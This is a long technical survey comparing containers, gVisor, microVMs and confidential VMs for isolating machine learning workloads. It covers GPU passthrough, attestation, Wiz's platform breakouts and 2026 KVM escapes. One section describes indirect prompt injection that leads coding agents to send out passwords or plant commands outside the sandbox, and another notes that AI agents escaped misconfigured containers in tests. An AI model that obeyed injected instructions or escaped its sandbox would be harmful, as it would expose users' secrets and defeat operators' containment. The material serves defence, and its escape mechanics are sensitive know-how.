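Firecracker started as a reduced version of crosvm, the virtual machine monitor that Google wrote for Chrome OS. AWS removed crosvm's USB code and its code for a simulated GPU. AWS also decided not to pass physical devices through to guests, although passthrough is faster and AWS uses it in the ordinary virtual machines it rents out. Agache and colleagues explained that hardware was "not yet up to the task of supporting thousands of ephemeral VMs". A server has only a few GPUs, so a thousand short-lived guests cannot each have one.

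Passthrough also conflicts with how Lambda makes money. AWS allocates its microVMs up to ten times the memory and processor time that a server has, because most of them are idle at any moment. A GPU may read or write any part of its guest's memory without warning, so the host must reserve physical memory for the whole guest and cannot allocate it to another.

Firecracker 1.16 still offers no passthrough. Its PCI support only changes how a guest communicates with Firecracker's simulated devices, so it doesn't give the guest access to a physical GPU, even though GPUs are PCI devices. Version 1.16 can also add PCI devices to a running guest as a preview feature, but only simulated disks, persistent memory and network cards.

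A team that wants both a separate kernel and a GPU can use Kata with a monitor that supports GPU passthrough, but not Google Cloud's ready-made microVMs. Cloud Hypervisor itself can attach a GPU, so the limit must come from another part of the service. Part of the reason is probably that these microVMs run inside another virtual machine, so the GPU would have to pass through both layers.

### What an attacker can reach

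The table compares what hostile code can attack directly under each arrangement. It excludes network services and storage systems outside the sandbox, which the operator has to protect separately under any arrangement.

| | Hardened container | gVisor | MicroVM without a GPU | Virtual machine with its own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls to the host's kernel | Every call the filter allows | None; gVisor's kernel makes calls from a short list | None; the monitor makes calls from a short list | None; the monitor makes calls, and how many depends on the monitor |
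| KVM in the host's kernel | Not involved | Not involved by default | Exposed | Exposed |
| Simulated devices | None | None | A few | A few, plus the code that presents the real card |
| GPU driver in the host's kernel | Exposed if the job uses a GPU | Exposed to selected commands | Not involved | Not involved while the guest has the card |
| GPU firmware | Reachable through the host's driver | Reachable through the host's driver | Out of reach | Exposed through the card's registers |

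For workloads that need only a CPU, a microVM and gVisor provide similar isolation. Both put a second kernel between the hostile code and the host, and both confine the software around that kernel. The microVM adds separation enforced by the processor, but it also exposes KVM, where one bug may be enough for the code to escape. The number of system calls is a poor basis for choosing between them, because one badly written call can be more dangerous than a hundred simple ones.

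The difference is clearer for GPU work. gVisor exposes the host's GPU driver to selected commands, while passthrough exposes the firmware, which is the software that runs on the card itself. An attacker who takes over the driver is inside the host's kernel, but if an attacker takes over the firmware, the IOMMU still confines the card to one guest's memory.

### NVIDIA's recommendation

In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026), NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, recommends a separate kernel for coding agents. These agents write and run programs, and their own safety checks cannot monitor a program once it has started. The Red Team accepts a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine.

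The Red Team recommends isolation in a virtual machine but does not make it mandatory. Its mandatory measures are to block network access to arbitrary sites and to stop the agent from writing outside its working folder or changing any configuration file. The Red Team is mainly worried about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a file in a public code repository. These instructions can make an agent send out a password or plant a command that runs later outside the sandbox, and neither requires a kernel flaw. Blocking network access is therefore more important than setting up a virtual machine.

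NVIDIA's own OpenShell likewise leaves microVMs optional. The guidance gives solid support for virtual machines as an additional layer, but less for the view that a shared kernel is never acceptable. It also covers agents on developers' computers, not training clusters with many tenants.

### Does direct access to the GPU weaken the boundary?

Supporters of containers object that passthrough gives up part of what makes a virtual machine safe. Hypervisors are considered safe because they expose a small, simple interface, but a modern GPU is large and complex. gVisor forwards only listed commands to the card, while a guest with passthrough can write anything to the card's registers. If the guest manages to alter the firmware, a reset may not undo the change, and the next tenant could then receive a compromised card. The operator in the OpenStack discussion wrote in 2018 that passthrough means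 giving up the whole device and "arguably whole server if you are really concerned about security".

Supporters of virtual machines reply that containers also expose the GPU to hostile code. The code reaches the card through the host's driver, which may reject some harmful commands but is a large target inside the host's kernel. With passthrough, a compromised card can read main memory only through the IOMMU, which protects the host and the other guests as long as the operator has set up both it and the device groups correctly.

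This reply works for the host and for tenants using the machine at the same time, but not fully for the next tenant, who depends on the reset and on the card's own checks against altered firmware. A company that keeps its GPUs for its own training jobs can largely ignore this problem. For a provider that rents the same card to successive strangers, the safest arrangement, which the OpenStack operator hinted at, is to give each tenant a whole server and inspect the firmware before anyone else uses it.

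## The case for encrypted virtual machines that the operator cannot read

Page tables stop a guest from reading its host's memory, but they don't protect the guest's memory from the host. The hypervisor writes the second table, which maps the guest's pages to real memory, so it can find and read any of them. An operator with administrator rights can copy a customer's training data or a model's weights while the job runs, without leaving any sign inside the virtual machine. Encrypting the disk and the network does not prevent this, because a program has to decrypt its data in memory before it can compute with them.

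gVisor and Firecracker leave the same gap. In the talk that Superuser reported, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser listed both among the sandboxes that still assume a trustworthy host. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private language model services, identifies two parties who can read a user's queries on such a system: the company that runs the service, and the cloud provider that rents it the virtual machine. Neither has to be dishonest for this to matter, since an intruder who takes over the host gets the same access.

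Supporters of confidential VMs want to prevent everyone on the host from reading what is inside the VM. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a court cannot make a provider hand over queries it cannot read. It also points out that weights decrypted only inside the protected machine are as hard to steal as the queries.

### What the hypervisor can no longer do

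Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are confidential VM technologies in which the processor gives each virtual machine its own temporary encryption key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, explains that an engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. The program inside the virtual machine works on unencrypted data as usual, and the hypervisor never has the key.

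Encryption alone does not stop a hostile host from tampering with a guest's memory. The host could put back an old copy of a page, or change the second table so that the guest's page 12 points to a different place in memory. TDX hardware detects this kind of tampering, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Earlier AMD processors encrypted memory but lacked the same protection against changes, which is why NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP.

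The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, gives it processor time and can switch it off at any moment. Neither the processor makers nor NVIDIA tries to prevent this. The host also keeps its ordinary defences against the guest, so an operator who distrusts a customer's code loses no protection.

Devices such as network cards also cannot read the guest's encrypted pages, so the guest marks some pages as shared, which lets the host and its devices read them. The guest has to encrypt private data before putting it in shared pages, using the usual encryption for network connections and disks.

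But the host also supplies the software that the virtual machine starts from, and it could supply a kernel that sends all the data out. Encrypting memory would not prevent this, because the malicious kernel would run inside the encrypted virtual machine. The processor therefore measures the firmware, the kernel and the first start-up files by computing hashes of them, which it keeps in registers that the host cannot alter. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the input changes.

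### Attestation as a protocol

Attestation lets a remote party check those measurements before trusting the machine with a secret. For example, a model's owner might store the weights encrypted and keep the key k on a key server. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages in which Intel's processors produce the evidence. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) gives the method for returning the key.

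1. **Nonce.** The key server sends n, a random number that it will never use again. A host that recorded an honest machine's answer yesterday cannot pass it off as today's.
2. **Report.** The guest creates a fresh pair of keys and asks the processor for a report. The report contains the measurements m and a field that the guest fills in, here with n and its new public key p.
3. **Signature.** The report carries a code that only the same machine can check. A small protected program on that machine checks it and signs the contents, which turns the report into a quote that anyone can verify.
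4. **Certificate chain.** The key server checks the signature, then the certificate for the signing key, and so on up to the manufacturer's root certificate, of which it already holds a copy.
5. **Comparison.** The key server looks for m in its list M of approved measurements.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the key server encrypts k so that only the holder of the private key belonging to p can read it.

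In symbols, the guest sends

q = Sign(m, n, p)

and the key server answers with Encₚ(k) only if the signature is valid, n is the number it has just sent, and m ∈ M. The host carries both messages and can use neither. It cannot replace p with a key of its own without spoiling the signature, and the private key exists only in the guest's encrypted memory.

Manifold Labs rents out computers owned by anonymous people, so it has good reason to distrust operators. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), written by Manifold and Intel employees, describes its system. Each owner of a machine downloads a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. A small program in the start-up files sends a quote to a key server. The server releases the disk key only if the measurements in the quote match those Manifold calculated when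 it built the image, so the disk stays locked if the owner has changed the kernel.

The virtual machine then repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. Manifold also ties each virtual machine to its owner's network address, which makes it harder to copy the disk and start it elsewhere. If that address changes, the owner permanently loses access to the virtual machine. The scheme takes the machine's owner out of the trusted computing base but leaves Manifold in it, because Manifold builds the image and decides which measurements to approve.

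### From SGX enclaves to whole machines

Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protected only one part of a program, called an enclave. In 2016 Olga Ohrimenko and colleagues ran machine learning in SGX enclaves on data pooled from several owners. The host could not read the contents of the enclaves' memory but could see the order of memory accesses, so the researchers had to rewrite the algorithms to make that order independent of the data.

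Enclaves were poorly suited to machine learning. Their drawbacks, according to Song and colleagues, included limited memory, awkward system calls and poor compatibility with existing software. MIRI, a research institute, notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers had to write programs specially for enclaves. Enclaves also had no protected way to use a GPU.

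Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2018, got around the last problem by lending an untrusted GPU only the matrix multiplications. To multiply a private input x by the weights W, the enclave adds a random vector r and sends out the sum. The GPU returns

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr,

and the enclave subtracts Wr, which it has worked out in advance. It then checks the GPU's answer with a random test that takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. The GPU never sees x, but it needs W in plain form, so Slalom protects a user's query and not the model.

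Graviton, also from 2018, proposed changing the part of the GPU that processes commands. Its inventors could not alter NVIDIA's hardware, so they tested the idea by emulation, according to Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA later released the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

By then processors could protect whole virtual machines, so developers no longer had to rewrite anything. But the protected boundary now includes the guest's entire operating system and all its libraries, whereas an SGX enclave might have held a few thousand lines of code.

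### How an NVIDIA GPU joins

A GPU can compute only on unencrypted data, so the data must reach its memory without the host reading them on the way. The operator attaches the GPU by passthrough and switches it to confidential mode. The GPU then blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region covering most of its memory. It also turns off the performance counters and debugging connections that could reveal what a program is doing.

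According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the guest's driver and the card's firmware agree on a secret when the driver starts. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even from someone who reads every message. The driver derives all its working keys from this secret. An H100 uses 44, with separate keys for commands, error reports and each direction of data transfer.

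The guest must next verify that it is connected to a real GPU with approved firmware. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacture. The card derives a second key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses that key to sign its attestation report. A verifier inside the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute another. It also checks with NVIDIA that every certificate is still valid, and compares up to 64 measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. GPU programs can start only after these checks succeed.

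The customer now has two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU, and needs to know that they belong together. Manifold puts the GPU's report into the guest-supplied field of the processor's report, so one signature covers both.

The card still cannot read the guest's encrypted memory. Data reach the card through a staging area in shared memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.

1. The driver encrypts the data inside the guest's private memory.
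2. It copies the encrypted data to the staging buffer, which the host can also read.
3. The GPU fetches them by direct memory access, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into its protected region.
4. Results come back the same way under a different key.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so if the host resends an old message, it causes an error. Users' programs run unchanged, though the extra copying and encryption take time.

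### What changed from Hopper to Blackwell

Hopper was poorly suited to jobs that need several GPUs. The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode allows eight, but NVIDIA did not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between the cards, in order to preserve performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink.

| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell |
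|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential VM | One | All eight in the server | Up to eight |
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted data in a staging buffer | Encrypted data in a staging buffer | Encrypted data in a staging buffer, with a direct encrypted link to follow |
| Between GPUs | Not applicable | Plain data | Encrypted data |

On an eight-GPU Hopper server, parts of the model and its intermediate results can cross NVLink unencrypted. To read them, an attacker would need to tap the links or switches inside the server. That is difficult for a remote intruder but more realistic for the operator, whom encrypted virtual machines are supposed to keep out.

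The direct link would let a trusted GPU read the guest's private memory, and the hardware would encrypt everything that passes between them. According to the white paper, Blackwell supports it with compatible processors, firmware and drivers. Software support has been slower. Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 that both generations still relied on staging buffers, and Linux gained its first support for the direct link with version 6.19 in February 2026.

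Accounts differ on whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a comparison of protected processors and GPUs, reports that Blackwell encrypts it and the H100 does not. NVIDIA's white paper does not list this among Blackwell's improvements, so customers should not count on it. The memory sits inside the same package as the chip, and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against the sophisticated physical attacks needed to read it there.

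### Apple's deployment on Google Cloud

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple launched it in 2024 in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would run on Google Cloud, the first time the service had used another company's data centres.

Apple had promised users that even its own staff could not read their requests, and now had to extend that promise to servers that Google runs. The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which checks the hardware and the start-up process. Apple Must, a news site, quotes Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić as saying that the service's five requirements have not changed. They include "no privileged runtime access", which means administrators must have no way into the running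 system, and "verifiable transparency", which means outsiders must be able to check the software.

For the second of these, Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Publishing it matters because confidential VMs normally give customers no view of the host.

The deployment is good evidence that the technology is ready for ordinary commercial use. It is weaker evidence of security, because the descriptions come from companies with a product to promote. Apple's users also depend on Google for the Titan chip, so the operator is still partly inside the trusted computing base.

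### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

In June 2025, Anthropic wrote a paper with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, on how a model owner, a cloud provider and a user could keep their secrets from one another. The paper describes a design, not a running service. Inside the protected environment, a general-purpose program loads the encrypted model, obtains the key through attestation and answers queries. Everyone can inspect the program because it contains no secrets of its own.

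Pattern Labs and Anthropic spend much of the paper on where to keep the key that decrypts the weights, because encrypted memory doesn't protect the weights if an attacker can use the key elsewhere. The easiest place is the cloud provider's key service. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can then edit the rule that reserves the key for attested machines, and decrypt the weights without attacking the virtual machine. The provider could also bypass the rule.

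A model owner can run a key server on its own hardware instead, if its engineers can build one that checks attestations correctly. The strictest option is to create the key inside the protected environment and never let it out. A RAND report on protecting weights calls for this at its two highest security levels, which cover theft by state-backed groups. This is hard in practice because some of these environments have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

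The owner also needs to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. If the owner replaces the loading program to fix a serious bug but forgets to remove the old version from the list, an attacker who controls the host can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the bug to get at the weights.

### What the study of NVIDIA's design found

NVIDIA has published parts of its driver, but most of the code behind its confidential mode is closed, including the firmware on the card and the central parts of CUDA. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out what they could about the mode by modifying the open parts of the driver, intercepting calls to the closed parts and reading NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 attached to a confidential VM on an AMD server.

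Researchers first checked the barrier around the card by reading its control registers from the host, about 4.2 million positions in all. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value that was neither zero nor an error. With it on, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 positions, and NVIDIA has not published what most of them are for.

They then examined six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and the card.

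| Route | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the card's control processor | The contents | Headers and queue positions; changing them might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents | Timing, which may reveal the size of larger transfers |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents | A counter that shows when an error has occurred |
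| Memory shared between processor and GPU | The contents and most control data | Some queue data for the card's security processor, though it should reject forged commands |
| Wiping of memory before reuse | Commands carry a signature that reveals changes | The commands themselves, and the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

With these weaknesses, a hostile host could mostly learn something about what the GPU is doing, and in a few places it might interfere with the order of operations. None of them would let it read a customer's data or weights. This is a large improvement over an ordinary virtual machine, where the operator could read everything. Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed control data and disguising the timing.

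The last row matters most because weights and user data travel mainly through CUDA, and the researchers could not check whether CUDA encrypts them. They saw it fetch the right encryption keys and inferred that it should encrypt the data, but they labelled this as speculation. Their results come from an H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so they may not apply to Blackwell.

### Trust in the chip maker

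A customer who no longer trusts the operator has to trust the manufacturer instead. NVIDIA puts the identity key into the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the measurements that count as correct and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. A successful attestation therefore shows that the card is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes or hidden functions. Someone who stole one of the signing keys behind the certificates could forge attestations for a machine with no protection.

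Intel and AMD play the same role for the processor. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including ways to extract data through side channels or with physical access. Such a flaw also undermines the GPU's protection, because the confidential VM holds the keys to the encrypted session.

Supporters can fairly answer that the manufacturer does not usually run the customer's machine. An attacker with access to the host can steal data from an ordinary virtual machine, but to steal it from a confidential VM they also need either a flaw in the chip or the manufacturer's help. This argument is convincing for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider, but less convincing for a customer whose main fear is the manufacturer or a government that could pressure it.

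### When the attested software leaks

Attestation does not show that the loaded software is safe. A program that writes every query to a public log will still pass if its measurements are on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code open to everyone whose secrets it handles. They also want a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file. Without one, whoever compiled the program could have added something that is not in the source.

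Software that isn't malicious can still have bugs, and widely used libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow have had serious flaws. Chantasantitam and colleagues stress that attestation covers only the starting configuration. An attacker who exploits a flaw after the program has started can replace the weights or redirect the output without changing the measurements. Manifold's repeated attestations would not normally catch this either, since they show that the machine is still a genuine confidential VM that started from the approved image.

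Chantasantitam and colleagues propose a monitor inside the virtual machine's firmware. It checks the program's writes to memory and its jumps between functions, and records whether anything other than the requested model affected the output. The prototype runs on existing Intel processors, but they tested it on decision trees and small neural networks, without a GPU or a full operating system, so it is a long way from covering a large language model.

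A confidential VM gives no extra protection to an engineer who loads a model file containing hidden code, because the code runs inside the encrypted memory as part of the job. It also prevents the operator from spotting the attack by inspecting the guest's memory, as they might with an ordinary VM.

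## How often the software boundary breaks, and how far an attacker then gets

Supporters of containers and virtual machines disagree mainly about how often a shared kernel fails in practice. Most of the public evidence on machine learning platforms comes from Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers ran their own code on these services and tried to reach other customers' data. Wiz sells tools that look for such weaknesses, so it benefits from alarming results. But NVIDIA, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP acknowledged and fixed the problems Wiz reported.

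### Two flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Before a container can use a GPU, a program must connect it to the host's driver. This is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with high privileges while the container is starting. According to Wiz, some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force at that point. The toolkit must also handle files from the container's image, the package of software that the container starts from. On a platform that accepts customers' images, an attacker may have written those files.

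CVE-2024-0132, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, was a timing flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked that certain files were inside the container but used them only later, and a malicious image could change them in between. The image's author could then read every file on the host and use that access to take over the host.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September to fix it. The fix was incomplete, so operators who installed it straight away were still exposed. NVIDIA gave the remaining hole its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and closed it in version 1.17.4.

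CVE-2025-23266 was a simpler flaw. One of the toolkit's privileged set-up programs accepted settings from the container's image, and a malicious image could use them to run its own code on the host as administrator. Wiz demonstrated this in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA published a fix in July. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the feature responsible, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*.

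Both flaws were in the toolkit, not the Linux kernel. The toolkit acts outside the container with its own privileges, so a stricter system-call filter would not have helped. gVisor did not stop the 2024 flaw either. Wiz confirmed that an attacker could use it to bring the host's files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step to full control needed changes on some versions of Linux. The attack bypassed gVisor's kernel, and the claim by gVisor's supporters that an attacker needs two flaws to escape holds only for attacks that go through that kernel.

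### Three platforms that run strangers' models

In Wiz's 2024 studies of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, the researchers started from inside a container. All three services run customers' code by design, so the researchers did not need to exploit a flaw to get there.

Wiz researchers uploaded a model file with hidden code to the Hugging Face service that lets visitors try out models. From its container, the code could reach the cloud's metadata service, which gives each machine its identity and credentials. The researchers used these to pose as the host machine within the Kubernetes cluster and read secrets stored there. Those secrets could have given them access to other customers' models. Amazon's Kubernetes service often lets containers reach the metadata service by default.

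A second Hugging Face service builds and hosts small applications. The finished applications ran in a tightly restricted environment, but the build step could reach an internal container image store that required no password. Anyone who ran code in that step could overwrite other customers' images. Wiz recommended that Hugging Face block access to the metadata service and require authentication for the image store. Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues and strengthened the isolation of the areas where models run.

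Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, which hosts customers' models. The container itself isolated the researchers fairly well. They could not easily reach the host, and their container had no credentials for the cluster. But it shared a network with a trusted companion program, which passed it requests from the rest of Replicate. The researchers used this connection to reach a central queue that held the prompts and results of many customers. They could read requests and showed that they could change the answers.

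In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), Replicate admits that it already knew it had to encrypt this internal traffic but had put the work off because it believed the network isolation around the containers was sound. Replicate removed the containers' special network rights on 2 February 2024 and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone besides Wiz had used the flaw.

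Wiz found five flaws in SAP AI Core, which trains and runs models for business customers. A proxy limited what each training job could contact, and the platform blocked most dangerous settings but allowed two, one of which let a job bypass the proxy. The internal services beyond it mostly accepted requests from anyone who could connect. According to Wiz's *SAPwned*, the researchers found cloud keys in the settings of a logging service, and six shared drives with customers' code and training data. They then used a service for installing software to become administrators of the whole cluster, where they could read the keys to customers' own accounts at AWS and other providers.

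SAP fixed the first of these flaws in February 2024, but Wiz got around the fix within two weeks, and SAP needed until May to finish. Wiz concluded that better protection of the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident.

### Would a virtual machine have stopped these attacks?

| Case | Boundary that failed | Effect of a separate virtual machine per tenant |
|---|---|---|
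| NVIDIA toolkit, both flaws | The container, while it was starting | Contains the attack if the toolkit runs inside the guest |
| Hugging Face, trying out models | The block on the cloud's metadata service, which was missing | Little, unless the operator also blocks that service or gives the guest an identity with few rights |
| Hugging Face, building applications | Access control on the shared image store | None, because the build step has to send its image to the store |
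| Replicate | The network between the model and its companion program | None if both run in the same virtual machine; contains the attack if the companion runs outside on a separate network |
| SAP AI Core | The proxy, then the unprotected internal services | Helps if the host enforces the network rules from outside the guest |

The toolkit flaws are the only ones that a virtual machine would clearly have contained, and even that depends on what else is inside the virtual machine. The machines in a rented Kubernetes cluster are usually virtual machines already, but several customers' containers may share one, and each machine holds credentials for the cluster. An attacker who escapes from a container into such a machine can use those credentials without attacking the hypervisor. Kata is better in this respect because it keeps the cluster's credentials on the host, outside the small virtual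 machine that holds the job.

At Replicate, however, Kata would probably have put the model and its companion in the same virtual machine, because it runs all of a pod's containers in one. At Hugging Face, a microVM might have had the same gap, as Google Cloud's microVM pods do by default.

The cloud company Vercel avoids the weakness that Wiz found at SAP. It runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM and enforces the network rules on the host, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Code that takes over the guest therefore cannot change the rules.

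Researchers outside Wiz have found similar problems. *ModeLeak*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes how a poisoned model on Google's Vertex AI could have copied the other models of the team that deployed it. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the poisoned model and the victim's models were in the same tenant's environment. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that AI agents have also escaped from misconfigured containers in controlled tests.

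These cases support the container side's claim that configuration matters more than the kernel. They do not show that a shared kernel is safe, because Wiz's researchers had little reason to attack the kernel when they had an easier way in.

### Recent escapes from KVM

In 2026, researchers published at least five flaws that let a guest virtual machine attack a Linux host running KVM.

| Flaw | Where it was | What the attack needs | What the researchers showed or reported |
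|---|---|---|---|
| ITScape | KVM's simulated interrupt controller on Arm processors | An Arm host | The first public escape from KVM on Arm |
| Januscape | KVM's older memory code, since 2010 | Nested virtualization on an Intel or AMD host | An escape that earned a $250,000 bounty from Google |
| Zapscape | The same memory code | Nested virtualization | A file created on the host with administrator rights |
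| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM's nested page tables | Nested virtualization on an AMD host | A guest could read and change the memory of the host and other guests |
| PwnEscape | The host kernel's network code, since 2008 | A virtual network card on an affected host | A memory leak on production servers, and a full takeover in a laboratory |

Hyunwoo Kim discovered both ITScape and Januscape, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Januscape was in the code KVM used before processors could translate a guest's addresses through two tables. In that older method, the hypervisor maintains a combined table itself. Most guests no longer need it, so few people had reviewed the code, according to an expert quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. KVM still uses this method for nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another.

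GajShield, a firewall company, describes Zapscape as a flaw in the same part of KVM. *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, passes on advice to turn off nested virtualization until kernels with a fix for the AMD flaw are available. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, gave the same advice for Januscape.

An operator who rents out whole virtual machines can easily disable nested virtualization, but customers then can't run microVMs inside them. Allowing nesting lets customers isolate their own jobs more strongly, but it may weaken the boundary between customers. gVisor does not need nested virtualization, which was one of Tencent's reasons for choosing it.

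ITScape and PwnEscape do not depend on nesting. Paulos Yibelo found PwnEscape in August 2026, during a public challenge in which Vercel offered up to $1 million in total for breaking out of its sandboxes. A guest may leave some of the work on an outgoing network packet to the host and attach instructions for it. The host's kernel did not check these instructions well enough, so following them could change a part of the packet that the kernel had already checked. The kernel then relied on the outdated check.

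Yibelo read about 32 bytes of the host's memory per packet on Vercel's production servers, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, an article for a German hardware site. Reading another customer's password that way would be serious, but less so than taking over the server. Early reports were more dramatic than the confirmed results, and Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* repeated a claim of complete control over other customers' sandboxes.

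Yibelo achieved the takeover in a laboratory, where Firecracker was running with administrator rights and without the jailer that normally confines it, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. Nobody has shown publicly whether the jailer would have stopped this attack. The jailer has had flaws too, including one, disclosed by AWS in January 2026, that could be used to overwrite files on the host (*CVE-2026-1386*). AWS said PwnEscape did not affect its Lambda, Fargate or EC2 services.

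PwnEscape weakens the argument that a virtual machine is safe because its interface is small. A microVM's guest makes no system calls to the host's kernel, but that kernel still processes every packet the guest sends. gVisor is probably less exposed to this flaw, because its own network code builds the packets and a program inside it cannot normally choose the instructions attached to them.

Shared kernels were no more secure over the same period. In May 2026 Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that reliably gave an ordinary user administrator rights on most major versions of Linux. In response, AWS (2026) had to replace the computing environments behind SageMaker, its machine learning platform. Six months earlier, AWS (2025) had updated runc, the program that starts most containers, across its services.

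This record slightly favours virtual machines. Three of the five KVM flaws need a feature that an operator can switch off, whereas Dirty Frag worked on ordinary installations. An attacker in a container can also use a kernel flaw directly, but an attacker who gains administrator rights in a guest still has to escape the virtual machine.

### Other hypervisors and GPU drivers

KVM's record does not apply to other hypervisors, because Xen, VMware and Microsoft's Hyper-V have different code and different users. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three flaws in VMware's virtualization products and warned that attackers appeared to be using them already. An attacker with administrator rights in a guest virtual machine could use the flaws to reach the hypervisor.

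There is less evidence about GPU drivers, even though the driver was the weakest point in gVisor's defence. Wiz set out to study whether a shared GPU could expose one customer's models to another, but its researchers set that work aside when they found that the Container Toolkit offered an easier way to escape the container. No escape through the driver is well known, but that may only be because few people have looked for one.

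Operators can also use virtual GPUs to share one card among several virtual machines. NVIDIA's software on the host divides the card and handles requests from every guest, so an error in it can expose the host. NVIDIA's security bulletins have listed flaws in this software that a malicious guest could use to corrupt memory. GPU passthrough avoids that software but requires a whole card for each guest.

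### Why a count of flaws is not a rate of compromise

The number of published flaws on each side doesn't show which is safer, because a published flaw shows only that somebody looked for a mistake and found one. KVM contained the Januscape flaw for 16 years, and the network code contained PwnEscape for 18. Both became more dangerous in 2026 because researchers now have better tools and larger rewards, not because KVM had got worse. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with the help of an AI model, for less than $700 in model fees. If such searches become routine, the number of published flaws will rise even while the software improves.

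Flaws also differ in how many machines they affect, which a simple count of flaws doesn't show. Wiz estimated that the 2024 toolkit flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. AWS (2026) confirmed that the flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI code did not affect the default settings. How long a flaw stays open also matters, since an operator may fix it within a day or leave it for months.

To estimate how often microVMs fail, we need to know how many of them run hostile code and for how long, as well as the number of incidents. AWS runs far more microVMs than most companies run containers, so even a very safe design might produce several incidents there.

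An escape rate based on known attacks omits those that nobody noticed. In July 2026 UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known use of Januscape by attackers, and Clubic reported in October that nobody had publicly established malicious use of PwnEscape. These reports are mildly reassuring, but a guest that reads host memory may leave few traces, and a provider that discovers an escape has commercial reasons not to publicise it.

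Wiz's studies have a different bias, because its researchers chose services where they expected to find problems, and companies seldom publish reports about boundaries that held. The researchers broke into several well-known platforms, so such failures were not isolated accidents, but the studies don't show what share of all platforms would fail.

### The chance of failure and the reach after failure

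Two separate quantities determine how much harm an attack does. One is the chance p that an attacker gets through the boundary. The other is the reach n, the number of tenants whose data the attacker can then get at. For a single attempt,

expected number of tenants exposed = p × n.

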